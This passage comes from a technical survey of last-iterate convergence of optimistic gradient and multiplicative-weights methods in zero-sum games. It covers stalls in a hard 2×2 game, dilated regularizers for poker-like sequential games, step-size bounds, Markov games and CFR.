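| 130 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 250 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 2,600 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 10⁻²⁹ | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 5,100 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

At first, the row player uses row 1 less often than at equilibrium, so column 2 has the higher payoff for the column player, who moves towards it. This shift makes row 1 the better row. The probability of row 1 reaches its equilibrium value of 0.990 after about 130 steps, but by then the column player's log-odds have fallen to about −2.5.

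In the flat stage that follows, the column player's log-odds must recover by about 2.5, but they gain at most ηδ = 0.001 per step, so the recovery takes some 2,500 steps. Row 1 remains the better row throughout, and the row player's log-odds keep growing, from 4.6 to about 68. With δ = 0.001, the recovery takes about ten times as many steps.

The overshoot begins when the column player passes its equilibrium probability. Row 2 is now the better row, but its probability is about 10⁻³⁰, and the row player won't switch to it until row 2's gains cancel the advantage that row 1 accumulated over 2,500 steps. Until then, the row player plays row 1 almost always, so column 1 remains better by δ and the column player keeps moving in the same direction for another 2,500 steps. Then the row player switches, column 2 becomes better, and the pair of strategies returns close to its starting point and begins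 another, slightly smaller loop.

The duality gap can't be used to predict this. In the flat stage the gap is about δ(1 − y₁), so it stays near 0.01 and declines slowly as the column player recovers. After the crossing it is about y₁ − ½ + δ, which reaches 0.1 within 400 steps and 0.4 within 2,500. A small gap proves only that the current pair is an approximate equilibrium, so later pairs can still have a large gap.

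Later loops shrink slowly. Near the equilibrium, the linearisation from the previous section gives α = 0.005 for OMWU and 0.05 for OGDA at η = 0.1. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 184,000 steps for OMWU and 1,800 for OGDA. Raising η to 0.3 shortens OMWU's flat stage to about 830 steps, and a tenfold reduction then takes about 20,000 steps for OMWU and about 190 for OGDA.

### What the theorem guarantees

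Cai and colleagues turned these stages into a proof. For OMWU with any fixed η ≤ ½, started from the uniform distribution, there are constants c and c′ such that for every small enough δ, the duality gap in A_δ is at least c′ at some step

t ≥ c/(ηδ).

Because c′ does not depend on δ, OMWU's last iterate has no uniform convergence rate, whereas OGDA's does. Suppose a function f(T), tending to zero, bounded OMWU's gap after T steps in every 2×2 game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Then f would be below c′ from some step T₀ onwards. But if δ is small enough that c/(ηδ) exceeds T₀, the corresponding game has a gap of at least c′ after step T₀, which is a contradiction.

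The constants in the proof are far from the behaviour in the table. For the entropy regularizer, c is about 0.017 and c′ is about 6.5 · 10⁻⁷, and these values hold only for δ below roughly 10⁻⁶. That is enough for the impossibility result, but it doesn't cover δ = 0.01, where the evidence for the large overshoot comes from simulation and from estimates like those above. The simulations do agree with the theory on the scaling. At η = 0.1, Cai and colleagues found that the length of the flat stage grows in proportion to 1/δ.

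OMWU can also stall in larger games. If each action in A_δ is replaced with n identical copies, OMWU splits each probability equally among the copies and otherwise behaves as before. The hard game therefore has 2n × 2n versions, and for OMWU the two players can have different numbers of copies.

### Forgetfulness

Cai and colleagues attribute the overshoot to a lack of forgetfulness. OMWU uses the sum of all past gradients, so the 2,500 that favoured row 1 still count in full when row 2 becomes the better row, and only a comparable total favouring row 2 can cancel them.

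Their theorem covers optimistic FTRL with four kinds of regularizer:

- negative entropy, which gives OMWU
- squared length
- the log barrier, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities
- the Tsallis entropies, a family built from powers of the probabilities

Rewriting the algorithm as mirror descent, with a base point instead of a sum, makes no difference for entropy, the log barrier or the Tsallis entropies. These all become infinitely steep at the boundary, so the base point never reaches it, and its distance from the boundary still contains all the information about the past.

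Squared length is the exception, and OGDA avoids the problem because its base point stops at the boundary. In A_δ with η = 0.1, OGDA also has a flat stage, because the column player's probability of column 1 rises by only ηδ/2 = 0.0005 per step and needs nearly a thousand steps to recover. But the row player stays at exactly x₁ = 1, which is 0.01 away from its equilibrium probability. Once row 2 becomes better, the row player covers that distance in about 30 steps, and the column player overshoots by only about 0.01. Optimistic FTRL with the same regularizer keeps the full sum, so it overshoots as OMWU does.

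The same distinction may explain why regret matching, a classical learning rule, performs much worse in practice than its variant regret matching⁺ in solvers for large games, although their regret guarantees are similar. Regret matching corresponds to FTRL and regret matching⁺ to gradient descent. Researchers had already suspected that regret matching adapts slowly because it accumulates too much negative regret.

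### Shrinking the steps

The theorem assumes a fixed step size. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing steps would not help, since smaller steps make the players move even more slowly while they are going in the wrong direction. They tested

η_t = 1/√(0.1 + the sum of all earlier squared gradient lengths)

on A_δ with δ = 0.01. OMWU cycled as before. The loops were smaller than with a fixed step size, but each took more steps to complete.

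The result of this test may not hold for other adaptive rules. The gradients in A_δ do not tend to zero, so the sum of their squared lengths keeps growing and η_t shrinks roughly like 1/√t. The rule of Hsieh and colleagues sums changes in the gradient instead, and its step size converges to a positive value. But that rule still has a full memory of past gradients, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the overshoot.

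### Energy and payoff variance

Forgetfulness explains the loop but not how fast the loops shrink. In May 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues gave a quantitative account for games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action. They follow the vectors that OMWU exponentiates, which are −η times the x-player's running sum of gradients and +η times the y-player's, each with the latest gradient counted twice. Call these vectors r and s. The energy is

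F = ln(the sum of e^(r_i)) + ln(the sum of e^(s_j)).

This energy changes by the same amount as the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current pair. Since ln x_i = r_i − ln(the sum of e^(r_k)), and similarly for y, the KL divergence equals a constant plus F − (x\*·r + y\*·s). The sum in parentheses never changes. Against x\*, every strategy of the y-player has the same expected payoff, the value of the game, and the same holds for y\*. Each gradient therefore adds −η times the value to x\*·r and +η times the value to y\*·s, and the two cancel.

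As in matching pennies, a plain step is tangent to a level curve of a convex function, here F, so it raises the energy. The optimistic correction more than reverses this increase. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that each OMWU step after the first lowers the energy by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4, where

V = the variance of (Ay)_i when i is drawn from x + the variance of (Aᵀx)_j when j is drawn from y.

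Their expansion also gives the typical loss, which is close to η²V/2 for small steps because the correction removes about η²V and convexity adds back about half of that.

V measures how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ, weighted by how often the player uses them. If a player almost always uses one action, the variance of that player's payoffs is close to zero, even if another action would be much better. V also measures the curvature of F in the direction of the step, and F is almost flat where the strategies are close to the boundary. For the x-player, the curvature matrix of F is H_p from the previous section, evaluated at the current strategy.

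In A_δ with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the KL divergence starts at 0.638. By the estimate η²V/2, it falls to about 0.621 in the first 250 steps, while both players still mix. It falls by only about 0.0004 over the next 4,700 steps, because the row player's variance is practically zero when it almost never uses row 2, and the column player's is at most δ²/4 when its two columns give nearly the same payoffs. The KL divergence falls quickly again when the row player switches back, so a complete loop of about 5,200 steps reduces it by about 5%.

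Lazarsfeld and colleagues observed this uneven decay in simulations with η = 0.2, both in 2×2 games and in 10×10 games with a diagonal payoff matrix. When the equilibrium was close to the boundary, the KL divergence alternated between long plateaus and short drops.

### The sharper linear rate

To turn the energy loss into a rate, V needs a lower bound in terms of the KL divergence itself. Let m_t be the smallest current probability of the x-player times the smallest current probability of the y-player, and let σ be the smallest singular value of the payoff matrix after removing row and column means, restricted to directions that sum to zero. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that V is at least σ²m_t times the KL divergence, so each step multiplies the divergence by at most

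e^(−η²σ²m_t/20).

OMWU can therefore slow down either because m_t is small, which happens when the strategies come close to the boundary, or because σ is small, which means the payoffs barely respond to certain changes in strategy. Either can occur without the other. A game can have a uniform equilibrium and an arbitrarily small σ, or an equilibrium near a corner and σ = ½.

Since the divergence can't rise much above its starting value, m_t has a floor. For a uniform start with n and m actions, the result after t steps is

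KL ≤ 2 · KL₀ · exp(−(η²σ²/20) · (nm)^(−2/p_min) · t),

where KL₀ is the initial divergence. The bound of Wei and colleagues has a factor exponential in 1/p_min in front as well, and the new analysis removes it. The exponential dependence inside the rate remains. For A_δ with δ = 0.01, the factor (nm)^(−2/p_min) is about 10⁻¹²¹.

The step-size condition is also severe:

η ≤ 1/(4(54σ_max + 9)),

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. This allows about 0.0035 in A_δ and 0.002 in matching pennies, far below the ⅓ of Orabona's theorem for payoffs between −1 and 1. Lazarsfeld and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and their own simulations used a step size dozens of times larger.

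### How much of the slowness is real

Lazarsfeld and colleagues describe the exponential dependence on 1/p_min as optimal, on the strength of a lower bound. For every T ≥ 3, they construct a 2×2 game with p_min = 1/T and a set of starting points from which

KL ≥ KL₀ · exp(−40η² · e^(−1/p_min) · t) for all t up to T.

Each player starts with an extremely small probability on its second action, between e^(−3T) and e^(−2T). The bound also covers only the first T = 1/p_min steps, which are too few for the pair of strategies to leave the corner. It proves that OMWU can be exponentially slow over those steps, but not that a whole run from the uniform distribution takes exponentially many steps.

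Other results in the same line of work suggest that it doesn't, at least in small games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied 2×2 games in which the players' equilibrium strategies use their rarer actions with probabilities δ_p and δ_q, both at most 1/10. They proved that for a run from the uniform distribution, once the number of steps T reaches the order of log(1/δ_q)/(η²δ_p²δ_q²), the last iterate has a duality gap of order e^(−η√T/2). This number of steps is large but polynomial, because the pair of strategies can't stay near the boundary for ever. In every window of 40/(ηδ_pδ_q) steps, it spends at least 1/η steps where both rare actions have at least a third of their equilibrium probability, and there the energy falls at a reasonable speed.

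A direct calculation for A_δ supports this. Near the equilibrium, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 18/(η²δ) steps, and a loop at the start of the run takes about 5/(ηδ) steps. Both grow like 1/δ. The stalls therefore do occur in this game, but from a uniform start they are nowhere near the 10¹²¹ in the general bound. Nobody has yet proved a polynomial bound of this kind for the last iterate in larger games.

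### The best iterate

Since A_δ has a small duality gap for thousands of steps before the overshoot, saving the best pair so far might work much better than keeping the last one. In a 2025 follow-up, Cai and colleagues proved that it does for 2×2 games whose equilibrium uses every action. They combined two bounds to show that, with a uniform start and η ≤ 1/10, the smallest gap in the first T steps is at most of order T^(−1/6), uniformly over all such games.

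1. Early in the run, the pair reaches a gap of order p_min. Until then, the smallest gap after t steps is at most of order (log t)²/(ηt).
2. Over T steps, the mean of the gaps is at most of order T^(−1/4)/√p_min.

If p_min is below T^(−1/6), the early bound is good enough. Otherwise, the bound on the mean is at most T^(−1/4) · T^(1/12) = T^(−1/6).

The bound on the mean also holds in larger games with such an equilibrium. To prove this, we split the run into blocks of B steps and, in each block, compare the players with their best responses at the start of the block. Their combined regret against these fixed responses is at most of order 1/p_min, however long the block, so it adds up to at most order T/(B·p_min) over all blocks. The best responses change during a block, but only as fast as the strategies move. The squared moves have a finite sum, so the moves themselves add up to at most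 order √T, and the changes in best responses add at most order B√T to the sum of gaps. Choosing B to balance the two terms bounds that sum by order T^(3/4)/√p_min.

The mean of the gaps is the expected gap at a step chosen at random, and OMWU has no polynomial uniform rate for it. Cai and colleagues showed that in A_δ the gap stays above a constant for a block of order 1/δ steps, which begins after at most order (1/δ)·log(1/δ) steps. The mean gap can therefore be as large as order 1/log T. In the run estimated above, the gap exceeds 0.1 at roughly two fifths of the steps in the first loop. Researchers had often proved best-iterate rates by bounding the mean, but this method can't give a polynomial uniform rate for OMWU.

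Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved the best-iterate rate for 2×2 games to order √(log T/T), using their smaller step sizes. They use the energy analysis for long runs, and for shorter ones they show that the pair repeatedly passes through a region where the gap is of order δ_pδ_q. They write out the proof for games where the rare-action probabilities are both at most 1/10 or both at least 1/10, but not for the mixed case, which includes A_δ. The T^(−1/6) result does cover A_δ. They conjecture that the faster rate holds for games of any size.

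None of this extends to the KL divergence. For every T ≥ 2, Lazarsfeld and colleagues give a 2×2 game in which, starting from uniform strategies, each of the first T iterates has a KL divergence of at least 1/9. At equilibrium, both players use their first action with probability 1 − δ, where δ = 1/(6e^T). The x-player's log-odds move too slowly to get near their equilibrium value in T steps, and until they get near it, the y-player has no reason to use its first action more than half the time.

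The duality gap can be small in such games because the payoffs hardly depend on the strategy that is far from equilibrium. In a milder example, the payoffs are 0.01 and −0.09 in the first row and −0.09 and 0.81 in the second. Both players use their first action with probability 0.9 at equilibrium. If they instead use it with probabilities 0.95 and 0.5, the gap is only 0.045, but the KL divergence is 0.39.

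The uniform guarantees for OMWU in 2×2 games, from a uniform start and with a fixed step size, are as follows:

| | Duality gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | none | none |
| Random iterate | at best order 1/log T | none |
| Best iterate | order √(log T/T) | none |

The uniform start matters for the best iterate. If one player initially gives an action a probability of about e^(−2T), the gap can stay above 1/6 throughout the first T steps. A nearly pure strategy is therefore a bad starting point for OMWU, even if it comes from solving a similar game.

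### How to recognise a stall

The tuning procedure in the previous section lowers η when the largest gap in a window starts to grow. This is the wrong response to a stall, because a smaller η makes the stall longer. A stall and too large a step size look different on a plot of single steps. Near an equilibrium, a step size just above the limit makes the pair circle about once every six steps, with growing swings. In a stall, the gap changes smoothly over hundreds or thousands of steps.

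The running sums give more information than the gap. Three signs point to a stall:

- **One player is almost pure, and its rarest action is still becoming rarer.** This alone is not conclusive, because the equilibrium may not use that action.
- **The other player's log-odds drift at a steady rate.** In the flat stage of A_δ, they rise by 0.001 at every step. In a run that is about to finish, they settle down.
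- **The payoff disadvantage of the rare action is shrinking.** In A_δ, row 2 goes from 0.42 worse than row 1 to equally good during the flat stage. If a rare action becomes the better one while its probability is still tiny, the overshoot has begun.

The sums also give a lower bound on the length of the overshoot. At step 3,000 in the table, the row player's log-odds in favour of row 1 are about 66, and they must fall to 4.6. The payoff difference is never more than 0.51, so the log-odds can fall by at most about 0.051 per step, and the whole fall takes at least 1,200 steps.

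While the gap stays flat at size g, no action's payoff can exceed the player's current average by more than g, so at small step sizes an action's probability grows by a factor of at most about e^(ηg) per step. A rarely played action therefore needs at least 1/(ηg) steps to become e times as likely. With g = 0.009 and η = 0.1, that is about 1,100 steps, so one can learn almost nothing about where the run is going from a few hundred steps with a flat gap. To judge whether OMWU has settled, it is better to wait for several multiples of 1/(ηg) steps.

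Often one good pair is enough, so the program can stop as soon as the gap meets the target. In the example, the gap reaches 0.01 after about 130 steps. Reaching 0.001 requires the loops to shrink, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps at η = 0.1.

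## Running the methods in sequential games

In a sequential game such as poker, a player makes several decisions, sees only some of the cards and learns from each of the opponent's moves. One can write such a game as a matrix with a row or column for every complete plan of action, but the number of plans multiplies with each decision point. The sequence form avoids this growth and keeps the problem as min over x, max over y of xᵀAy. Only the sets of valid strategies change, so OGDA and OMWU need new ways to keep their strategies valid.

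### The sequence form in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

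The first player has six decision points, two for each card. With the queen, for example, the first choice is between betting and checking, and if the player checks and the opponent bets, the second choice is between folding and calling. A sequence is a list of the player's own actions up to some point. The sequence form stores one number per sequence, the product of the player's own probabilities along it. If the player checks a queen 80% of the time and then calls a bet half the time, the four numbers are

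bet 0.2, check 0.8, check-fold 0.4, check-call 0.4.

The four numbers for each card satisfy the linear equations bet + check = 1 and check-fold + check-call = check. With a constant 1 for the empty sequence, the vector x has 13 entries. The second player also has six decision points, one after a check and one after a bet for each card, and y has 13 entries too.

The expected payment is now bilinear, because the probability that a hand ends in a particular way is the product of the chance of the deal, the weight on the first player's sequence and the weight on the second player's sequence. If the first player holds the queen and the second the jack, which happens in one deal out of six, the line check, bet, call wins the first player two chips. The matrix A, which lists what the first player pays, therefore has −2/6 in the row for "queen: check-call" and the column for "jack: bet after a check".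 It has 30 non-zero entries out of 169, one for each way a hand can end. With ordinary probabilities, the payment would include the product of the first player's probabilities of checking and calling, so it would not be linear in x.

The construction requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or saw. Under this condition, one can convert ordinary strategies to sequence form and back in polynomial time without changing the payoffs (Piliouras, Sim and colleagues, 2022, *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games*).

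The set of valid vectors is a treeplex, which is built from probability simplexes, one per decision point. Simplexes for different observations, such as different cards, form a Cartesian product. A simplex that follows one of the player's own actions is scaled by that action's probability. There are far fewer sequences than complete plans. The first player in Kuhn poker has 27 plans and 13 sequences. With 13 cards instead of three, the player would have 1.6 million plans but only 53 sequences.

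### Plain and dilated regularizers

As in a matrix game, each update minimises η·gᵀz + D(z, ẑ), where the regularizer determines the distance D from the base point ẑ. Both usual choices of D make this minimisation easy on a simplex, but on a treeplex the choice also determines how hard it is. Lee and colleagues compared four versions, which they call VOGDA, VOMWU, DOGDA and DOMWU, where the prefix V stands for "vanilla" and the prefix D for "dilated".

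The two plain versions apply the usual formula to the whole vector without using the tree structure. Plain OGDA uses half the sum of z_i², so every update is a projection onto the treeplex. Plain OMWU uses the sum of z_i ln z_i. Despite its name, it has no simple multiplicative update on a treeplex, so each update requires solving a convex optimisation problem numerically.

A dilated regularizer instead has one term per decision point:

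ψ(z) = the sum over decision points j of α_j · z_parent(j) · R(q_j).

Here q_j holds the action probabilities at j, R is an ordinary regularizer on the simplex, and z_parent(j) is the probability of the player's own sequence that leads to j, or 1 if there is no such sequence. The weights α_j are positive constants. Using squared length as R gives dilated OGDA, and using negative entropy gives dilated OMWU.

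The update is fast to compute because the reaching probability z_parent(j) multiplies everything that depends on the choice at j, both the losses and the regularizer. The best choice at j is therefore the same however likely the player is to get there, so the program can solve the last decisions first.

### The bottom-up and top-down passes

The bottom-up pass starts at the decision points with nothing below them. For each action a at decision point j, it computes a total loss

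c_a = g_a + the sum of v_k over the decision points k that follow a.

The entry g_a covers hands that end without another choice by this player, and v_k is the value already computed for a later decision point. With old probabilities q̂_a, dilated OMWU then sets

q_a ∝ q̂_a · e^(−η·c_a/α_j) and v_j = −(α_j/η) · ln(the sum of q̂_a · e^(−η·c_a/α_j)).

The value v_j lies between the smallest of the losses c_a and their mean under the old probabilities. Dilated OGDA replaces these formulas with

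q = Π(q̂ − (η/α_j)·c) and v_j = qᵀc + (α_j/(2η)) · ‖q − q̂‖²,

where Π is the projection onto a simplex. The top-down pass then rebuilds the sequence form by multiplying each q_a by the probability of its parent sequence.

Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start with equal probabilities everywhere, all weights are 1 and η = 1. For a first player with the queen, one update of dilated OMWU works as follows.

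1. Folding to a bet after a check has a loss of 1/6, and calling has a loss of 0, because the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack and the king. The new probabilities are 0.458 for folding and 0.542 for calling, and the value of this decision point is 0.080.
2. Checking has no loss from hands that end at once, because wins and losses cancel, so its total loss is 0.080. Betting has a loss of −1/6. The new probabilities are 0.561 for betting and 0.439 for checking.
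3. The top-down pass gives 0.439 · 0.542 = 0.238 for the sequence check-call and 0.439 · 0.458 = 0.201 for check-fold.

Dilated OGDA moves further with the same settings, to 0.583 for calling and 0.622 for betting. An optimistic step takes two such updates per player.

The work per dilated OMWU update is proportional to the number of sequences. Dilated OGDA adds a small sort at each decision point. Projection onto the whole treeplex takes on the order of P² log P operations, where P is the total number of sequence-form variables of both players. Leduc poker, a common test game with six cards and two betting rounds, has P = 674, so P² log P is about four million. Plain OMWU required so much computation that Lee and colleagues ran it only on Kuhn poker.

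### What is proved for the four versions

Plain OGDA has the strongest guarantees. A treeplex is a polytope, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues applies and gives a linear rate without assuming that the equilibrium is unique. The uniform 1/√T rate of Cai and colleagues and of Gorbunov and colleagues also applies, because it covers every closed convex strategy set. Piliouras and colleagues extended the linear rate to networks of players in which each pair of neighbours plays a sequential game and the payoffs of all players sum to zero.

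For dilated OMWU, Lee and colleagues proved a linear rate if the game has a unique equilibrium. The proof has the same two stages as the one for matrix games, but the constants are even worse. Its lower bound on the probability of a sequence that the equilibrium uses with probability z\* contains the factor

exp(−α_max · P² · ln(1/z_min)/z\*),

where α_max is the largest weight and z_min is the smallest starting probability. For a game as small as Kuhn poker, with weights of 1, a uniform start and z\* = ⅓, this factor is below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰.

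Kuhn poker itself doesn't satisfy the assumption. Its first player can bet a jack with any probability between 0 and ⅓ and still be at equilibrium, provided the player sets their other probabilities to match.

Under the same assumption, plain OMWU has only a 1/t rate. A linear rate requires the weight on unused actions to shrink steadily, a property that the proof for matrix games also relies on. Lee and colleagues could show this property for dilated OMWU from its explicit formula, but plain OMWU has no such formula.

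They proved that dilated OGDA converges, but without a rate, and describe two obstacles to a better result. Unlike entropy, the dilated squared distance gives no lower bound on the probabilities of used sequences. Also, the proof for plain OGDA requires the distance D to be at most a constant times the squared length of z − ẑ. This fails for the dilated version because q can change completely while a rarely reached part of z hardly moves. Convergence eventually becomes linear, but nobody knows after how many steps.

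The convergence proof also has a gap when the regularizer is dilated squared length. It assumes that the regularizer's gradient is continuous on the whole treeplex, and Lee and colleagues incorrectly list dilated squared length among the regularizers that satisfy this. Dilated squared length contains terms of the form z_a²/z_parent. Their gradient depends on the ratio z_a/z_parent, which has no limit as both numbers approach zero. The proof is therefore complete only if each player's limiting strategy reaches all of that player's own decision points. This condition fails in some equilibria of Kuhn poker, where a player always bets the king and so never reaches the decision that follows checking it.

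| Method | Work per update | Last iterate | Needs a unique equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OGDA | order P² log P | linear, and 1/√T uniformly | no |
| Plain OMWU | a numerical optimisation | 1/t | yes |
| Dilated OGDA | one small projection per decision point | converges, no rate | no |
| Dilated OMWU | proportional to P | linear | yes |

### How far later work has closed the gaps

The most useful later result for dilated OMWU comes from *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a program can run OMWU on the matrix of complete plans without listing the plans. The weight of a plan is a product with one factor per sequence, so a recursion over the tree can add up the weights of exponentially many plans in time proportional to the number of sequences.

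This method, Kernelized OMWU, is the same as dilated OMWU with all weights equal to 1. The new probability of a complete plan is the product of its new action probabilities, and each chosen action contributes the factor q̂_a · e^(−η(c_a − v_j)). Since c_a contains the values of the decision points that follow a, each of these values cancels against the −v_k in a later factor. The product is therefore the plan's old probability times e^(−η·loss of the plan), times a factor common to all plans, which is the multiplicative weights update on the plan matrix.

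Theorems about OMWU in matrix games therefore carry over to this version of dilated OMWU. Farina and colleagues obtain a linear rate for any η ≤ ⅛, with payoffs scaled to a range of 1, if the plan matrix has a unique equilibrium. This condition is stronger than uniqueness in the sequence form, and it often fails. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player at equilibrium bluffs with a jack a third of the time and calls with a queen a third of the time. The player can mix over plans so that the two choices are correlated or independent, and the resulting play is the same, so the plan matrix has many equilibria.

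Orabona's theorem, which does not require a unique equilibrium, also applies to sequential games. It implies that dilated OMWU with weights of 1 converges to an equilibrium for every η < 1/(3L), where L is the largest absolute expected payoff over all pairs of complete plans, one for each player. In Kuhn poker L is 1.5 chips, so any η below 0.22 guarantees convergence. A uniform rate is impossible for sequential games too, because they include matrix games such as A_δ, in which each player makes one decision.

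In *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) instead added a regularizing term to the payoffs, with a weight that shrinks during the run. With this change, both dilated methods have a last-iterate rate of 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, for the duality gap and for the distance to the equilibria. These rates don't require a unique equilibrium, but they apply to the modified algorithms. Three questions about the original algorithms appear to remain open: a concrete rate for dilated OGDA, a linear rate for plain OMWU, and any rate for dilated OMWU when there are several equilibria.

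### The ceiling of 1/(8P)

All the theorems of Lee and colleagues require η ≤ 1/(8P). They get this limit from the condition η ≤ 1/(8L), where L is the Lipschitz constant, and the crude bound L ≤ P, which holds when all entries of A lie between −1 and 1, as they assume.

1. If y changes by dy, each entry of Ay changes by at most the sum of the absolute entries of dy. The same holds for Aᵀx and dx.
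2. F has P entries in total, so the length of its change is at most √P times the sum of the absolute changes in all P variables.
3. For a vector with P entries, the sum of absolute values is at most √P times the length. The two factors of √P give L ≤ P.

The true L is the spectral norm of A. For an M × N matrix with entries between −1 and 1, it is at most √(MN), which is never more than P/2. L can reach √(MN) only if every entry is 1 or −1, but most entries of a sequence-form matrix are zero, and the rest are multiplied by the probability of the deal.

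In Kuhn poker, P is 26 and the ceiling on the step size is 0.0048. A direct calculation with the stakes above gives a spectral norm L of 0.66, so 1/(8L) is 0.19, about 39 times the ceiling. Popov's condition for plain OGDA, η < 1/(3L), allows a step size of 0.50. Since the number of steps grows like 1/η² at small step sizes, a run at 0.0048 would take roughly 1,500 times as many steps as one at 0.19.

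The gap widens in larger games. Adding cards creates more sequences, which raises P, and spreads the probability over more deals, which makes the entries of A smaller. The value of 1/(8P) is about 0.0002 for Leduc poker and 0.00006 for a pursuit game that Lee and colleagues also used, which has 52 variables for one player and 2,029 for the other. Farina and colleagues call such step sizes impractically small. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) attributes the slow convergence of optimistic methods in practice to the small parameters that their guarantees require.

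For plain OGDA, a user can replace P with the spectral norm, because the theorem depends only on L. Power iteration works as in a matrix game and takes little computation when A is sparse. The convergence proof for dilated OGDA also uses only L, provided that the weights are large enough for the regularizer to satisfy the theorem. The linear-rate proof for dilated OMWU also uses the small step for other purposes, such as keeping consecutive strategies close together, so the proof would need to be rechecked with the spectral norm in place of P.

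### Weights as hidden step sizes

In the formulas for both dilated methods, η appears only in the ratio η/α_j, so the weight α_j sets a separate step size for each decision point. For example, a run with η = 1 and all weights equal to 100 is identical to a run with η = 0.01 and all weights equal to 1.

The theorems require weights large enough to make the regularizer 1-strongly convex, which means D(z, z′) is at least half the squared distance between z and z′. The required weights are largest near the start of the game. In *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017), the dilated entropy weight at a decision point includes a sum over the levels of the tree below it, with a factor of 2^r in the term for level r. At the same η, a player's strategy therefore changes more slowly at the first decisions than at the last ones.

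These weights make the theoretical step sizes in effect much smaller than 1/(8P). According to Liu and colleagues, the largest weight in the usual constructions is of order P². If we take this weight to be exactly P² in Leduc poker, the effective step size at the decision point with that weight is about 1/(8P³), or 4 · 10⁻¹⁰.

In their experiments, Lee and colleagues gave all decision points the same weight. They show that some common weight β is always large enough for the theorems to apply. They report the step size as η/β for the dilated methods and as η for the plain methods, so the same value in two plot legends can be within the proven range for one method and far outside it for another.

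Differences in payoff scale also make step sizes hard to compare. Lee and colleagues assume normalised payoffs, while Farina and colleagues ran their poker tests on raw ones. In a three-player version of Leduc poker, the raw payoffs have a range of 21, so η = 0.1 corresponds to η = 2.1 after rescaling to a range of 1. The equivalent step size must be larger because the update depends on the product of η and the payoffs, although Farina and colleagues write that it would be smaller. To compare two runs, one needs η/α_j times the payoff range at each decision point.

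### Markov games

In a Markov game, play moves between states that both players can see. In each state the players choose actions simultaneously, and the two actions determine a payment and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ below 1 scales payments t rounds ahead by γ^t. Play can return to the same state many times, so unrolling the game into a tree would create a separate copy of the state for every history that leads to it.

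If the players knew the value V(s′) of every state s′, each state s would be an ordinary matrix game with entries

Q_s(a, b) = payment + γ · (the expected value of V at the next state),

and they could run OGDA or OMWU in each state separately. But the values depend on the strategies that the players are still learning. Each state is then a matrix game whose payoffs drift, and an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

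Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent in Infinite-horizon Competitive Markov Games*, deal with this by updating the values more slowly than the strategies. Every state runs OGDA on its current matrix, and the value estimate follows

V(s) ← (1 − β_t)·V(s) + β_t · x_sᵀQ_s y_s,

with β_t shrinking like 1/t. The matrices thus settle down, and the strategies have time to adjust to each small change. The method is decentralised, because each player uses only the payoffs of its own actions and does not need to see what the opponent does. The squared distance of the last iterate from the set of equilibria falls like 1/T, with a game-dependent constant. The step size must be at most of order √((1 − γ)⁵/S), where S is the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and 100 states, this is 10⁻⁶ even before the small constant in front.

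In *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022) use OMWU in each state instead, again with slower value updates, and add an entropy bonus of weight τ to the payoffs. The last iterate converges linearly, but to the equilibrium of the game with the bonus. Setting τ roughly proportional to ε brings it within ε of an equilibrium of the original game, in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The step size must be at most of order (1 − γ)³/S, or 10⁻⁸ in the same example. If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds H, a step size of order 1/H is enough.

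## What happened in poker experiments

Poker solvers seldom use OGDA or OMWU. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and its variant CFR+ is the usual benchmark for new algorithms. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* that every solver for extremely large poker games has relied on regret matching⁺, the learning rule inside CFR+. Most tests of the optimistic methods use much smaller games, where a laptop can run thousands of iterations in minutes.

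### CFR and CFR+

CFR places a separate learner at each decision point. In every round, it works backwards from the end of the game to compute the total loss c_a of each action a. This resembles the bottom-up pass of the dilated methods, except that each later decision point contributes its expected loss under the current probabilities. The regret of action a is the average of the actions' losses under the current probabilities, minus c_a. The learner then uses regret matching, which adds up each action's regrets over all rounds and plays the actions in proportion to their totals, counting negative totals as zero.

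In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the first player holds a queen and all actions at each decision point start with equal probability. Folding to a bet has a loss of 1/6 and calling has a loss of 0, so the average loss is 1/12 and the regrets are −1/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling. Checking then has a total loss of 1/12 and betting has a loss of −1/6, so the regrets are −1/8 for checking and 1/8 for betting. After one round, the player therefore always bets the queen. Dilated OMWU with η = 1 raised the probability of betting only to 0.561.

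CFR has no step size. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 multiplies every regret by 100 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same holds at each decision point separately, so a learner whose losses are all a hundred times smaller than those elsewhere adapts just as quickly.

CFR+ changes CFR in three ways. It resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. The players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. The program returns an average strategy that gives round t weight t, so the second half of the run carries about three quarters of the weight.

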